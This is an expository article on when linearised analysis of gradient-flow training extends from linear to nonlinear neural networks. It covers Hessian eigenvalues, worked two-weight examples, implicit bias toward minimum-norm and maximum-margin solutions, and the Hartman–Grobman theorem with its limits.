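# When linearised analysis of neural network training extends from linear to nonlinear networks

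## What does it mean to treat training as a dynamical system?

A neural network is a function made of layers of simple operations, with many adjustable numbers called weights that determine its behaviour. Training changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs match a set of examples. A dynamical system is a state together with a rule for how that state changes over time. The classic example is the planets moving under Newton's law of gravitation. Training is also a dynamical system, with the weights as the state and the training algorithm as the rule. In *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks*, Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues (2026) call this the dynamics of the network and distinguish it from the dynamics on the network, which is the passage of an input through the layers while the weights stay fixed.

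Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that an experimenter knows the exact update equation and can record every weight at every step. But the equations are hard to analyse because they are nonlinear and couple the weights to one another, and a large network has billions of weights. Engineers therefore still find most training methods by trial and error. Simon and colleagues also think a theory would help with safety, since a technology that nobody can describe clearly is hard to regulate.

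Physicists who face equations like these solve a few simple cases exactly, then use those solutions to study harder cases. Simon and colleagues count deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear operations of ordinary networks, among the solvable cases in deep learning, and compare them to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics. Between 2017 and 2019, a group around Tomaso Poggio at MIT argued in a series of papers titled "Theory III" that results for linear networks carry over to nonlinear ones, because a nonlinear system close to a resting point behaves like a linear system.

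### Weights, losses and gradient flow

An ordinary network multiplies its input x, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights W₁, applies a fixed function σ to each entry of the result, and repeats this with the next matrix. With three layers the output is

f(x) = σ(W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁ x))),

although designers often leave out the outermost σ. The function σ is the activation. A standard choice is the ReLU, which returns a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so that its graph has a kink at zero. Without activations the output is simply W₃W₂W₁x, and the network is a linear network.

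The loss is a single number that measures how badly the outputs fit the training examples. For numerical targets, the usual choice is the square loss, half the sum over all examples of (f(xₙ) − yₙ)², where yₙ is the target for input xₙ. For two-class classification, with labels yₙ = +1 or −1, *Theory IIIb* (Poggio, Liao and colleagues, 2018) mostly discusses the exponential loss, the sum of e^(−yₙf(xₙ)). This is the simplest member of a family that includes the logistic and cross-entropy losses commonly used for classification. The square loss is zero when every output equals its target, but an exponential-type loss is positive for all finite outputs, and once every example is classified correctly, scaling up the outputs always lowers it.

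With the examples fixed, the loss L depends only on the weights, so it forms a landscape over the space of all weight settings. The gradient ∇L, the vector of partial derivatives, points in the direction of steepest ascent, and gradient descent takes repeated steps the other way:

w ← w − η∇L(w).

Here w is the vector of all weights and η is the step size, or learning rate. If η shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows in proportion, the sequence of jumps becomes a smooth curve that obeys

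dw/dt = −∇L(w).

This is gradient flow. The loss never rises along it, because dL/dt equals minus the squared length of the gradient. Most exact results concern the flow, since differential equations are easier to solve than recursions. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) takes this limit by assuming a small learning rate. Practical training also computes each step from a random subset of the examples, which adds noise that the flow leaves out.

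### Equilibria and the Hessian

An equilibrium, or critical point, is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, so gradient flow leaves them unchanged. It may be a minimum of the loss or a saddle, which the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes as a critical point where the loss decreases in one direction; the loss rises in others.

We can distinguish these cases using the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives with ∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ in row i and column j. Because H is symmetric, its eigenvalues are real and we can choose its eigenvectors as perpendicular axes in weight space. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its axis.

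Suppose the weights sit at an equilibrium w* plus a small displacement u. The gradient there equals Hu plus terms of the order of u². Linearisation drops those terms and leaves

du/dt = −Hu.

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, this equation multiplies the displacement by e^(−λt). If λ is positive, the direction is stable and the weights return to the equilibrium, faster when λ is larger. If λ is negative, the direction is unstable and the displacement grows. If λ is zero, the direction is neutral and the linearised equation predicts no motion.

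In a neutral direction, the terms that linearisation drops determine the dynamics. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, give the loss x⁴/4 as an example. Its second derivative at x = 0 is zero, yet the flow dx/dt = −x³ converges to 0 from every starting point. If the sign of the loss is reversed, the second derivative is still zero, but the flow diverges from every starting point except 0.

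An equilibrium is hyperbolic if its Hessian has no zero eigenvalue. For smooth dynamics, the Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that linearisation describes the qualitative behaviour near a hyperbolic equilibrium correctly. A minimum whose Hessian has a zero eigenvalue is degenerate, and the theorem does not apply to it.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows all of this has one input, one hidden unit without an activation, and one output. Its two weights a and b turn the input x into abx. Train it on a single example with input 1 and target 1, and the output is ab and the loss is

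L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²/2.

Saxe and colleagues found these dynamics inside much larger linear networks. For suitable starting weights, each independent component of the data obeys the same pair of equations, with the strength s of that component in place of the target 1. The flow is

da/dt = b(1 − ab), db/dt = a(1 − ab).

Both right-hand sides are zero on the hyperbola ab = 1, where the loss is 0, and at the origin, where the loss is ½, so these are the equilibria. The Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a², and both off-diagonal entries are 2ab − 1.

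At the origin this leaves zeros on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, with eigenvalues −1 and 1, so the origin is a saddle. The unstable direction is (1, 1), where both weights grow together and the loss falls. The stable direction is (1, −1).

At any point on the hyperbola, the eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b², so every minimum of this network is degenerate. The direction (a, −b) is neutral because it is tangent to the hyperbola, where the loss is zero everywhere. The direction (b, a) is perpendicular to the hyperbola, and the curvature of the loss in that direction varies from point to point, with a value of 2 at (1, 1) and just over 16 at (4, ¼).

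With a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical, the hyperbola has one branch in the upper right and another in the lower left. These branches are the floors of two valleys, and the origin is the saddle between them. The value of a² − b² stays constant along each trajectory, because the two weights' contributions to its rate of change cancel, so each trajectory follows a curve that meets the valley floor at a right angle. Trajectories that start above the line a = −b end on the upper branch, those that start below it end on the lower branch, and those that start exactly on it converge to the saddle.

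From a start at (2, −1.9), just above the watershed, the weights first move almost straight toward the saddle at the origin. They come within about 0.62 of it, then turn, leave along a path close to the unstable direction, and settle on the upper branch near (1.10, 0.91).

Linearising at the minimum (1, 1) describes motion across the valley well, with small displacements shrinking like e^(−2t). It is slightly wrong along the valley, because the valley floor is curved and the neutral direction is a straight line. The point (1.1, 0.9) lies in the neutral direction from (1, 1), so it never moves under the linearised equation, but the true flow moves it to about (1.104, 0.905).

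### Three meanings of "linear"

The two-weight network is a linear network with nonlinear training dynamics, which sounds like a contradiction only because the word "linear" has several uses.

A linear network is linear in its input, so doubling x doubles the output. Its training equations can still be nonlinear, and in the example they contain the cubic terms ab² and a²b. Saxe and colleagues stress this point, and they found that deep linear networks show behaviour also seen in nonlinear ones, such as long plateaus in the loss that end in sudden drops.

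A model may instead be linear in its weights, which is how statisticians use the word, as the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains. In their sense, w₁x + w₂x² is a linear model, although its graph is a parabola. The general form is wᵀφ(x) + f₀(x), where φ and f₀ are fixed functions of the input. With the square loss, gradient flow on such a model is a linear differential equation, which has an exact solution however far the weights move. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) gives a test for linearity in the weights. The test uses the tangent kernel, which is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at two inputs x and z. The model is linear in its weights exactly when this kernel stays constant as the weights move. For the two-weight network the kernel is (a² + b²)xz, which changes with the weights. In some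 nonlinear networks with very wide layers, the kernel stays nearly constant.

Finally, the dynamics may be linearised, which means replacing them with a linear approximation that is valid near one chosen point in weight space. This can be done for any sufficiently smooth network.

With the square loss, linearising the training dynamics at a perfect fit gives the same dynamics as training a model that is linear in its weights, namely the network's first-order expansion at that point. This is because the Hessian is the sum of two parts, a split that *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) sets out in general form as the Gauss–Newton decomposition. One part contains only first derivatives of the outputs and is the Hessian of the first-order expansion. The other multiplies second derivatives of the outputs by the errors on the examples, so it vanishes when every error is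 zero. At the saddle of the two-weight network, the whole Hessian comes from the part with the errors. A model linear in its weights could not have this saddle, because its square loss is convex.

Linearising the training dynamics is the proposed way to extend results from networks that are linear in their input to nonlinear ones. Nathan Srebro and colleagues had worked out where gradient descent ends up in linear classifiers. Poggio and colleagues set out to show that a nonlinear network, linearised at an equilibrium, ends up in the corresponding place, and that the linearisation describes the true dynamics near that equilibrium.

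### What a local analysis needs

Near an equilibrium, a system of coupled nonlinear equations can be approximated by separate one-variable equations, one for each eigenvector, whatever the network's architecture. The end of training is also where an answer would be most useful, because an overparametrised network, one with more weights than it needs to fit its training data, can fit them in many ways, and these may give different outputs on new inputs. Poggio and colleagues hoped to explain why such networks predict new examples well even when nothing in the loss favours simple solutions.

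All of this assumes that training ends near an equilibrium, and there is little evidence on whether it does for the largest models. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the Hessian's eigenvalues for a 120-billion-parameter model from OpenAI and reports some extremely large negative values, which no minimum would have. However, the measurement used short passages from a public text collection, and OpenAI has not disclosed its training data, so the result is only indicative.

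Even close to an equilibrium, the argument needs four further conditions, and small changes to the two-weight network show how each can fail. First, the loss must be smooth enough to have a Hessian. With a ReLU on the hidden unit, the output becomes b·max(a, 0). The loss is then ½ everywhere in the region a < 0, so the weights do not move there, and the Hessian does not exist at the origin.

The equilibria must also be isolated from one another, which they are not on the hyperbola. Chemnitz and colleagues state the general result for a smooth network with D weights and q outputs, trained on N examples, where D exceeds qN. For almost every data set, the weights that fit it exactly form a surface of dimension D − qN, if there are any. A network with a million weights and one output, trained on ten thousand examples, would have 990,000 neutral directions at every perfect fit. This is consistent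 with the studies of trained networks that Arjevani reviews, going back to 1998, in which most eigenvalues lie in a large cluster near zero and a few lie far from it. The cluster persists when the examples outnumber the weights, so an excess of weights over examples cannot fully explain it.

Linearising around a minimum requires the minimum to lie at finite weights. If the model is still the product ab, but the example has label +1 and the loss is the exponential e^(−ab), the only equilibrium is the saddle at the origin. From almost every starting point, ab grows for ever and the loss approaches zero without reaching it, so there is no minimum to linearise around.

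The fourth condition is that the steps be infinitesimal. Poggio and colleagues assume this when they replace gradient descent with gradient flow and drop the learning rate. A finite step that is too long for the curvature overshoots the bottom of the valley and increases the loss. In the two-weight network, no single step size avoids this along the whole valley, because the curvature a² + b² grows without limit along the hyperbola.

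## What does gradient descent do in a linear network?

A linear network with a single layer of weights and one output computes wᵀx. When gradient descent trains it with the square loss, the weights converge to the perfect fit closest to their starting point. With an exponential-type loss on two classes that a linear boundary can separate, the weights grow without bound, but their direction converges. Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2018) set out to extend both results to deep nonlinear networks in *Theory of Deep Learning III*. Linear networks with several layers are an intermediate case, because they can represent only the functions that a single layer can, but their training dynamics are nonlinear.

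### Regression with more weights than examples

Suppose there are N examples and each input has d entries, with d larger than N. The conditions wᵀxₙ = yₙ are then too few to determine w, so if one perfect fit exists, infinitely many do. The gradient of the square loss is

∇L(w) = Σₙ (wᵀxₙ − yₙ) xₙ.

Each term in the gradient is a number times an input vector, so every update adds a combination of the inputs to the weights w. All such combinations form the span of the data, so the part of w perpendicular to the span never changes. Only one vector in the span can satisfy all the conditions, because the difference between two such vectors would be both in the span and perpendicular to every input, and only the zero vector is both.

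If training reaches a perfect fit, the final weights are the perfect fit closest to the starting weights. They equal the minimum-norm solution, which is the shortest w that fits the data, plus the part of the starting weights perpendicular to every input, which training never changes. Starting from zero therefore gives the minimum-norm solution. Suppose the only training example has input (1, 2) and target 1, so that the perfect fits form the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. Gradient descent from (0, 0) moves along (1, 2) and stops at (0.2, 0.4). From (1, 1) it moves in the opposite direction and stops at (0.6, 0.2). The two end points differ by (0.4, −0.2), which is the part of the second start perpendicular to the input.

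This argument does not depend on the step size. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends it to every loss minimised at a single finite prediction, to updates computed from random subsets of the examples and, if the weights start at zero, to updates with momentum. The argument does not hold for every algorithm. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a matrix that may vary with the weights, and the paper gives an example in which different step sizes lead it to different perfect fits.

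The Hessian here is Σₙ xₙxₙᵀ, the same at every w, so the linearised equation is exact everywhere. Its eigenvalues are positive inside the span of the inputs and zero outside it. Every minimum is therefore degenerate, but the linearisation remains accurate because it drops no terms that could move the weights in a neutral direction. If w starts at zero, its component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ has covered a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the distance to its final value by time t. Stopping early thus leaves w close to zero along the directions with small λ, which the data constrain least. Poggio and colleagues describe this as implicit regularisation, in which the number of steps acts like an inverse penalty on large weights.

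The same reasoning covers any model that is linear in its weights, with φ(x) in place of x. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), which predates *Theory III*, makes this argument and warns that minimum norm does not predict how well a model generalises. One reason is that the norm depends on the units of the inputs. In the example above, the minimum-norm fit is the function 0.2x₁ + 0.4x₂. If the second input is in units ten times larger, the example becomes (1, 0.2), and the minimum-norm fit is roughly 0.96x₁ + 0.02x₂ in the old units. Both functions fit the example, but they give different predictions for almost every new input.

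### Classification of separable data

With the exponential loss, no finite weights bring the loss to zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts regression, which has a set of finite solutions, with classification of separable classes, where the meaningful object is the direction in which the weights move.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out that direction. Multiplying each input by its label makes all labels +1, so the data are separable if some vector v has vᵀxₙ > 0 for every n. The downhill direction is

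−∇L(w) = Σₙ e^(−wᵀxₙ) xₙ,

and its inner product with v is a sum of positive terms. The gradient is therefore nonzero at every finite w, and there are no equilibria. Gradient descent with small enough steps nevertheless drives the gradient towards zero, and that can happen only if every wᵀxₙ grows without limit.

A single weight with a single example at x = 1 shows how fast the weights grow. The flow is dw/dt = e^(−w), and its solution is w = log(t + e^(w(0))). Growth is logarithmic, and the starting value only shifts t by a constant, which soon ceases to matter. The general theorem of Soudry and colleagues has the same form:

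w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest vector with ŵᵀxₙ ≥ 1 for all n, and ρ(t) is a remainder. This vector is the solution of the hard-margin support vector machine, an older classification method, and its direction is the maximum-margin direction, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest example. The remainder stays bounded for almost all data sets, and for the exceptions it grows no faster than log log t. The direction of w therefore converges to that of ŵ from any starting point.

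A sketch of the proof assumes that the direction of w has a limit. Each example enters the gradient with the factor e^(−wᵀxₙ), so late in training, as w grows along its limiting direction, the examples nearest the boundary outweigh all others exponentially. These are the support vectors, which have the smallest wᵀxₙ. Almost all of the weights' final length comes from this late phase, so the limiting direction is a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. That property is the optimality condition for the shortest vector with wᵀxₙ ≥ 1, and since this problem has only one solution, the limit must point along ŵ. The full proof does not assume that a limit exists. It subtracts ŵ log t from the weights and shows that the leading terms cancel, leaving increments whose sum is bounded.

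An example with two data points shows how slow this is. Let the inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 2), both with label +1, so that ŵ = (1, ½). Starting from zero, the flow gives w₁ = log(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ log(1 + 4t). The ratio w₂/w₁ approaches 0.5, but it is 0.65 at t = 100, 0.55 at t = 10⁶ and still 0.525 at t = 10¹². The loss, by contrast, falls from 2 to about 10⁻⁶ by t = 10⁶. A third data point at (3, 3) would hardly matter late in training, because its term in the gradient shrinks like t^(−4.5), while the terms of the two support vectors shrink like 1/t.

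Soudry and colleagues prove in general that the loss falls like 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only like 1/log t. They offer this slow convergence in direction as one reason why test performance can keep improving long after a model classifies all its training examples correctly. Any part of the starting weights outside the span of the data never changes, as in regression, but here it becomes negligible because the rest of the weight vector grows without limit.

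Whether gradient descent finds the maximum-margin direction depends on the tail of the loss. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar, 2018) shows that it does for a large family of losses that fall faster than any power of the margin, but that it need not when the tail is heavier. The paper also shows that, with the exponential loss, increasing the step size as the gradient shrinks improves the convergence rate from 1/log t to log(t)/√t. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) finds that, with the logistic loss, the direction is the same even when constant steps are so large that the loss does not fall steadily, though this may not hold for other losses. The direction also depends on the algorithm, and Soudry and colleagues give the adaptive method Adam as an example with a different bias.

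### A second layer makes the dynamics nonlinear

In the two-weight network with target 1, the flow is da/dt = b(1 − ab) and db/dt = a(1 − ab). Both a² and b² change at the rate 2ab(1 − ab), so a² − b² stays constant. Saxe and colleagues trace this to a symmetry of the network, in which multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by it leaves the output unchanged. Noether's theorem, a result from physics, associates a conserved quantity with such a symmetry.

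The conserved quantity a² − b² is enough to find where training ends. It equals 0.39 at the start, (2, −1.9), and the only point on the upper branch of ab = 1 with that value is the known end point, (1.10, 0.91). This point is 2.95 from the start, while (2.40, 0.42), which also lies on ab = 1, is only 2.35 away. The linear regression rule that training ends at the perfect fit nearest the start therefore already fails for the weights of a two-layer linear network.

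To see the time course, write s for the product ab. By the product rule,

ds/dt = (a² + b²)(1 − s).

If a = b at the start, they stay equal, because a² − b² stays at zero. Then a² + b² = 2s, and s obeys the logistic equation

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s).

Its solution is s(t) = e^(2t) / (e^(2t) − 1 + 1/s(0)), a sigmoid. From a = b = 0.01 the product starts at 0.0001. It reaches 1% of the target at t = 2.3, half of it at t = ½ ln 9999 ≈ 4.6 and 99% at t = 6.9. The loss stays close to ½ until about t = 2.3. Starting weights ten times smaller would lengthen this plateau by 2.3 units of time and leave the shape of the rise almost unchanged. A single weight w with the same target obeys dw/dt = 1 − w and has no plateau. Starting from zero, it reaches half the target at t = 0.69.

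Linearisation describes the two ends of the sigmoid. Near the origin, both weights grow like e^t, so their product grows like e^(2t). Near the minimum, the error shrinks like e^(−2t). Describing the transition between them requires the nonlinear equation.

The restriction a = b also matters. In general, a² + b² equals √(δ² + 4s²), where δ is the constant a² − b². When δ is large, this factor barely changes during training, and the equation for s is almost linear. For example, from a = 10 and b = 0, the factor increases only from 100 to 100.02, and the product rises to 1 exponentially with no plateau. Over the same run, a changes by about 0.0005 and b by 0.1. So the same linear network can train with a long plateau or like an ordinary regression, depending on its initial weights.

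### Many layers and many outputs

For a network with weight matrices W₁, W₂ and so on, the conserved quantity becomes a matrix. Cohen and Razin (2024), in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks*, prove that under gradient flow

Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ − WⱼWⱼᵀ

is constant for each pair of neighbouring layers. The proof uses only the fact that the loss depends on the weights through their product, so it holds for classification losses too. The network is balanced if all these matrices are zero. Small random starting weights are nearly balanced, and because the imbalance stays fixed while the weights grow, it matters less and less.

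Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed in 2018 that a balanced network allows a closed equation for the product of its matrices, without reference to the individual layers. For two layers with product P = W₂W₁, and G for the gradient of the loss with respect to P, the equation in Cohen and Razin's notes is

dP/dt = −G(PᵀP)^½ − (PPᵀ)^½G.

A single layer would follow dP/dt = −G. The extra factors make P change faster in directions where it is already large and more slowly where it is small. With one weight per layer, both factors equal s, and the equation reduces to the logistic one.

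Saxe and colleagues solved the dynamics completely for a two-layer network with square loss under two further conditions. The first is that the inputs are whitened, meaning that their entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Learning then depends on the data only through the input–output correlation matrix, the average of yₙxₙᵀ. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes, each with an input pattern, an output pattern and a strength k, the singular value. The patterns of different modes are perpendicular to one another. If the inputs are animals and the outputs are their features, one mode might separate birds from fish.

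The second condition concerns the starting weights, which must connect each input pattern to its own output pattern through its own direction among the hidden units. The modes then never interact. Each has its own pair of numbers a and b, and for a = b its product follows

ds/dt = 2s(k − s).

Gradient descent learns each singular value k along a sigmoid, in a time roughly proportional to 1/k. With singular values of 4 and 1 and both products starting at 0.0001, the stronger mode is half learned at t = 1.3 and the weaker at t = 4.6. The loss drops from 8.5 to about 0.5, stays near there until about t = 3, and then drops again. Deeper networks that satisfy the corresponding conditions also split into separate modes, but they grow from small weights according to a different law.

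Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik had worked out the equilibria of such networks in 1989. In the terms used by Saxe and colleagues, the network at each equilibrium has learned some modes completely and the others not at all. The only stable equilibrium is the one where it has learned the strongest modes, as many as the hidden layer can represent. The rest are saddles, and every local minimum is a global minimum.

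Saxe and colleagues tested the solution outside its assumptions by training a linear network from small random weights, which do not satisfy the second condition, on 32 perpendicular inputs with 1,000 output features each. The sigmoids approximated learning reasonably well, though learning was somewhat delayed because the modes at first compete for hidden units. A network with tanh activations, a smooth S-shaped function, behaved similarly on the same task, but they expected this agreement to depend on the problem. A tanh network is nearly linear while its weights are small, and they warned that the solutions should become less accurate once it enters its nonlinear range.

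Depth changes the path of gradient descent, but a linear network can still end up computing the same function as a linear model with no hidden layers. Each row of the gradient for the first layer's weights, W₁, is a combination of inputs, so the rows of W₁ move only within the span of the data. If they start there, any perfect fit the network reaches is the minimum-norm fit as a function of the input, even when the weights don't have the smallest possible norm. For separable classes, Nacson and colleagues state that linear networks of any depth also converge to the maximum-margin direction.

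### Exact solutions with fewer assumptions

Kenji Fukumizu found in 1998 that a balanced two-layer network with whitened inputs obeys a matrix Riccati equation, which has a closed-form solution and is a matrix counterpart of the logistic equation. The solution does not require the starting weights to match the modes of the data. *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) replaces balance with a weaker condition, W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is any number. This is the matrix version of a fixed difference between b² and a². As λ moves away from zero, the solutions change from sigmoids to the nearly linear behaviour described above, known as the lazy regime. Random starting weights drawn in a common way nearly satisfy the condition when the layers are very wide. The solutions still require whitened inputs and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller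 of the input and output.

*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) sets the second layer to zero and draws the first at random, independently of the data, with an overall scale set by a small number ρ. The network then learns in two stages. In the first, which lasts a fixed time however small ρ is, the patterns in the network's tiny output rotate into line with those of the data while the loss stays the same. In the second, the singular values grow, and one of size k emerges at about time log(1/ρ)/(2k), the same dependence on k as in the two-weight calculation. The aligned start of Saxe and colleagues was a good stand-in for small random weights because training produces the alignment before the loss begins to fall. When the input, hidden and output dimensions all grow together, the separate steps merge into a continuous sweep from the largest singular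 value down.

Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, drop the balance condition and allow independent Gaussian starting weights. They expand the loss as a power series in time and sum the leading terms for very large models. For a two-layer linear network whose second layer is the transpose of its first, this gives the whole loss curve, which agrees well with simulations. However, this result is limited to a very simple target, the identity matrix.

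The assumption of whitened inputs is harder to drop. For general input correlations, a closed-form solution for the training dynamics is widely thought to be out of reach even with two layers. Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, study the simplest departure from whitening, in which the inputs vary much more along one direction than along all the others. For one output, unlimited data and small starting weights, they reduce the dynamics to two variables.

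In their main example, the input variance along the special direction is 21 times that along any other. The vector that the network should learn lies about 72 degrees from this direction, but the correlation between inputs and outputs lies only about 9 degrees from it. The weights first grow along the correlation, and the loss drops sharply. They then turn towards the correct vector, and the loss falls more gradually. Linearising the dynamics at the start predicts the growth but not the turn, because the correlation is the only direction in which the weights grow while they are near zero. With whitened inputs, the correlation and the correct vector point the same way, so the weights don't need to turn.

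## When does linearisation describe a nonlinear system?

Linearisation drops terms that may matter, depending on the eigenvalues of the Hessian H and on which features of the trajectories we care about, such as where they end, how fast they get there or which direction they approach from.

### The Hartman–Grobman theorem

The best-known result applies to any system dx/dt = f(x) with an equilibrium x\*, provided that f is continuously differentiable and x\* is hyperbolic. An equilibrium is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue of the Jacobian A, the matrix of first derivatives of f at x\*, has zero real part. For gradient flow, f is −∇L and A is −H, so the loss L must be twice continuously differentiable and its Hessian H at x\* must have no zero eigenvalues.

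The conclusion is that some neighbourhood U of x\* has a continuous, invertible map h, with a continuous inverse, that satisfies

h(x(t)) = e^(At) h(x(0))

for as long as the trajectory stays in U. Such a map is a topological conjugacy. It pairs each nonlinear trajectory with a trajectory of the linear system du/dt = Au, and the two pass through corresponding points at the same times.

The theorem does not specify how large U is. Consider a single weight x with the loss x²/2 − x³/(3r), where r > 0. The flow is dx/dt = −x + x²/r, and its linearisation at 0 is du/dt = −u, whatever the value of r. But the flow has a second equilibrium at x = r, while the linear system has only the one at 0, so U cannot extend to the right as far as r, which can be arbitrarily small.

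In this example the conjugacy is h(x) = x/(1 − x/r), which satisfies dh/dt = −h for all x below r. The existence of a conjugacy does not make the linearised equation accurate. Starting from x = 0.9r, the linearised equation predicts 0.9r·e^(−t). In the true flow h starts at 9r, and since h(x) is close to x near 0, x eventually follows 9r·e^(−t). At late times the linearised equation therefore has the right decay rate, but its prediction is too small by a factor of ten.

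### What a topological conjugacy loses

Two linear systems without zero or purely imaginary eigenvalues are topologically conjugate if they have the same number of stable directions and the same number of unstable ones, whatever the sizes of their eigenvalues. For example, the change of variables u = x³ turns dx/dt = −x into du/dt = −3u, whose solutions decay at three times the rate.

Directions can change too. Compare the system

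dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −2y

with the system

du/dt = −u, dv/dt = −v.

Let u = x and v = sgn(y)√|y|. For positive y, dv/dt = −2y/(2√y) = −√y = −v, and negative y works the same way, so the two systems are conjugate. Yet the paths in the (x, y) plane lie on parabolas y = cx², and every path that starts off the y axis approaches the origin tangent to the x axis, while the paths in the (u, v) plane are straight rays that approach the origin from every direction. The map straightens the parabolas by stretching the plane without limit near y = 0, where it sends y = 0.0001 to v = 0.01, for example.

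A topological conjugacy can map a slowly converging flow to one that converges exponentially. For the loss x⁴/4, the flow dx/dt = −x³ shrinks x roughly like 1/√(2t), but u = sgn(x)e^(−1/(2x²)) satisfies du/dt = −u. The linearisation of the flow at 0 is instead dx/dt = 0, so the Hartman–Grobman theorem does not apply. *A generalized global Hartman-Grobman theorem for asymptotically stable semiflows* (2025) studies continuous linearisations of this kind for stable systems in general.

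At a hyperbolic minimum, the signs of the eigenvalues already imply that all nearby trajectories converge to the minimum, so the topological conjugacy given by the Hartman–Grobman theorem adds little. The results for linear models concern lengths and directions, which a topological conjugacy need not preserve, and this limits the theorem's use for deep networks.

Under slightly stronger hypotheses, the conjugacy also preserves the direction from which trajectories arrive at the equilibrium. *Higher regularity of homeomorphisms in the Hartman-Grobman theorem for semilinear evolution equations* (2022) reviews a result that applies when the Jacobian varies regularly enough near the equilibrium, as it does if the loss has continuous third derivatives. The conjugacy h between a system and its own linearisation is then differentiable at the equilibrium, and its derivative there is the identity.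 Near the equilibrium, the difference between h(x) and x therefore becomes negligible compared with the length of x, so paired trajectories arrive from the same direction. The map v = sgn(y)√|y| could change the directions because it has no derivative at y = 0.

### Differentiable conjugacies

If h and its inverse are also continuously differentiable throughout the neighbourhood, h is a C¹ conjugacy. If M is the derivative of h at the equilibrium, the Jacobians A and B of the two systems satisfy B = MAM⁻¹, so they have the same eigenvalues, and the rates of approach and escape agree. Near the equilibrium, h also changes distances by no more than a fixed factor, so estimates of how long a trajectory takes to cross a region carry over from the linear system.

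Even a C¹ conjugacy need not preserve lengths and angles, because M can be any invertible matrix. For example, a change of units is smooth but can change the minimum-norm solution.

At a minimum with no zero eigenvalues, a C¹ conjugacy to the linearisation exists if the loss has continuous third derivatives. Philip Hartman proved the corresponding result for maps, and *On a differentiable linearization theorem of Philip Hartman* (Newhouse, 2015) reviews and extends it. *Koopman Operator Spectrum and Data Analysis* (Mezić, 2017) describes how to extend the conjugacy to the whole basin of attraction, the set of points from which the flow converges to the minimum. The construction follows the trajectory from x until it crosses a small closed surface around the minimum, applies the local conjugacy there, and runs the linear system backwards for the same length of time. The formula x/(1 − x/r)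 is an example, since it covers everything up to the next equilibrium.

This extension does not provide a formula for h, which is usually as hard to find as the trajectories. It also does not determine which basin contains the starting weights. According to *Modern Koopman Theory for Dynamical Systems* (2021), no single expansion of this kind converges uniformly over the whole space when a system has several equilibria.

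### Resonances

At a saddle, a C¹ conjugacy may not exist, however smooth the system. The following flow is a continuous-time version of an example by Hartman that Newhouse presents:

dx/dt = 2x, dy/dt = y + εxz, dz/dt = −z.

The product xz grows like e^t, which is also the rate at which y grows by itself. The nonlinear term therefore pushes y in step with its own growth, and the solution is y(t) = e^t(y(0) + εx(0)z(0)t). The linearised equation predicts y(0)e^t and misses the factor t. The Hartman–Grobman theorem still applies, and one conjugacy replaces y with

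Y = y − (ε/2)xz log|x|,

which satisfies dY/dt = Y. It is continuous, but its slope in x is infinite at x = 0 wherever z is not zero. Hartman's result rules out any C¹ alternative.

The problem disappears if the rates are slightly different. If the linear rates of x, y and z are α, β and γ, then

Y = y − εxz/(α + γ − β)

satisfies dY/dt = βY, and the change of coordinates is a polynomial. The denominator is zero exactly when β = α + γ. With β = 1.01, α = 2 and γ = −1, the linearisation is smooth, but the correction term has a coefficient of 100ε, so the coordinates are useful only very close to the saddle.

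The relation β = α + γ is an example of a resonance. In general, a resonance is an equation

λₛ = m₁λ₁ + m₂λ₂ + … + mₙλₙ

among the eigenvalues, where the coefficients mₖ are non-negative integers that add up to at least 2. Their sum is the order of the resonance. Each nonlinear term in the equations corresponds to one choice of coefficients, and removing it by a change of coordinates means dividing by the difference between the two sides. *Higher regularity of homeomorphisms in the Hartman-Grobman theorem* (2022) traces this line of work back to Henri Poincaré, who treated analytic systems, and then to Shlomo Sternberg. Sternberg's theorem states that an infinitely differentiable system has an infinitely differentiable conjugacy to its linearisation near a hyperbolic equilibrium without resonances.

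Resonances also occur at minima, but they do less harm there. The system dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −2y + x² has the resonance −2 = 2·(−1), and its solution y(t) = e^(−2t)(y(0) + x(0)²t) again contains an extra factor of t. The coordinate Y = y + x² log|x| removes the nonlinear term. This change of coordinates has a continuous first derivative but no second derivative at x = 0, which is consistent with Hartman's theorem, since it guarantees a C¹ conjugacy but not a smoother one. All the eigenvalues at a minimum have the same sign, so only finitely many relations need checking. If the largest curvature is less than twice the smallest, no resonance is possible.

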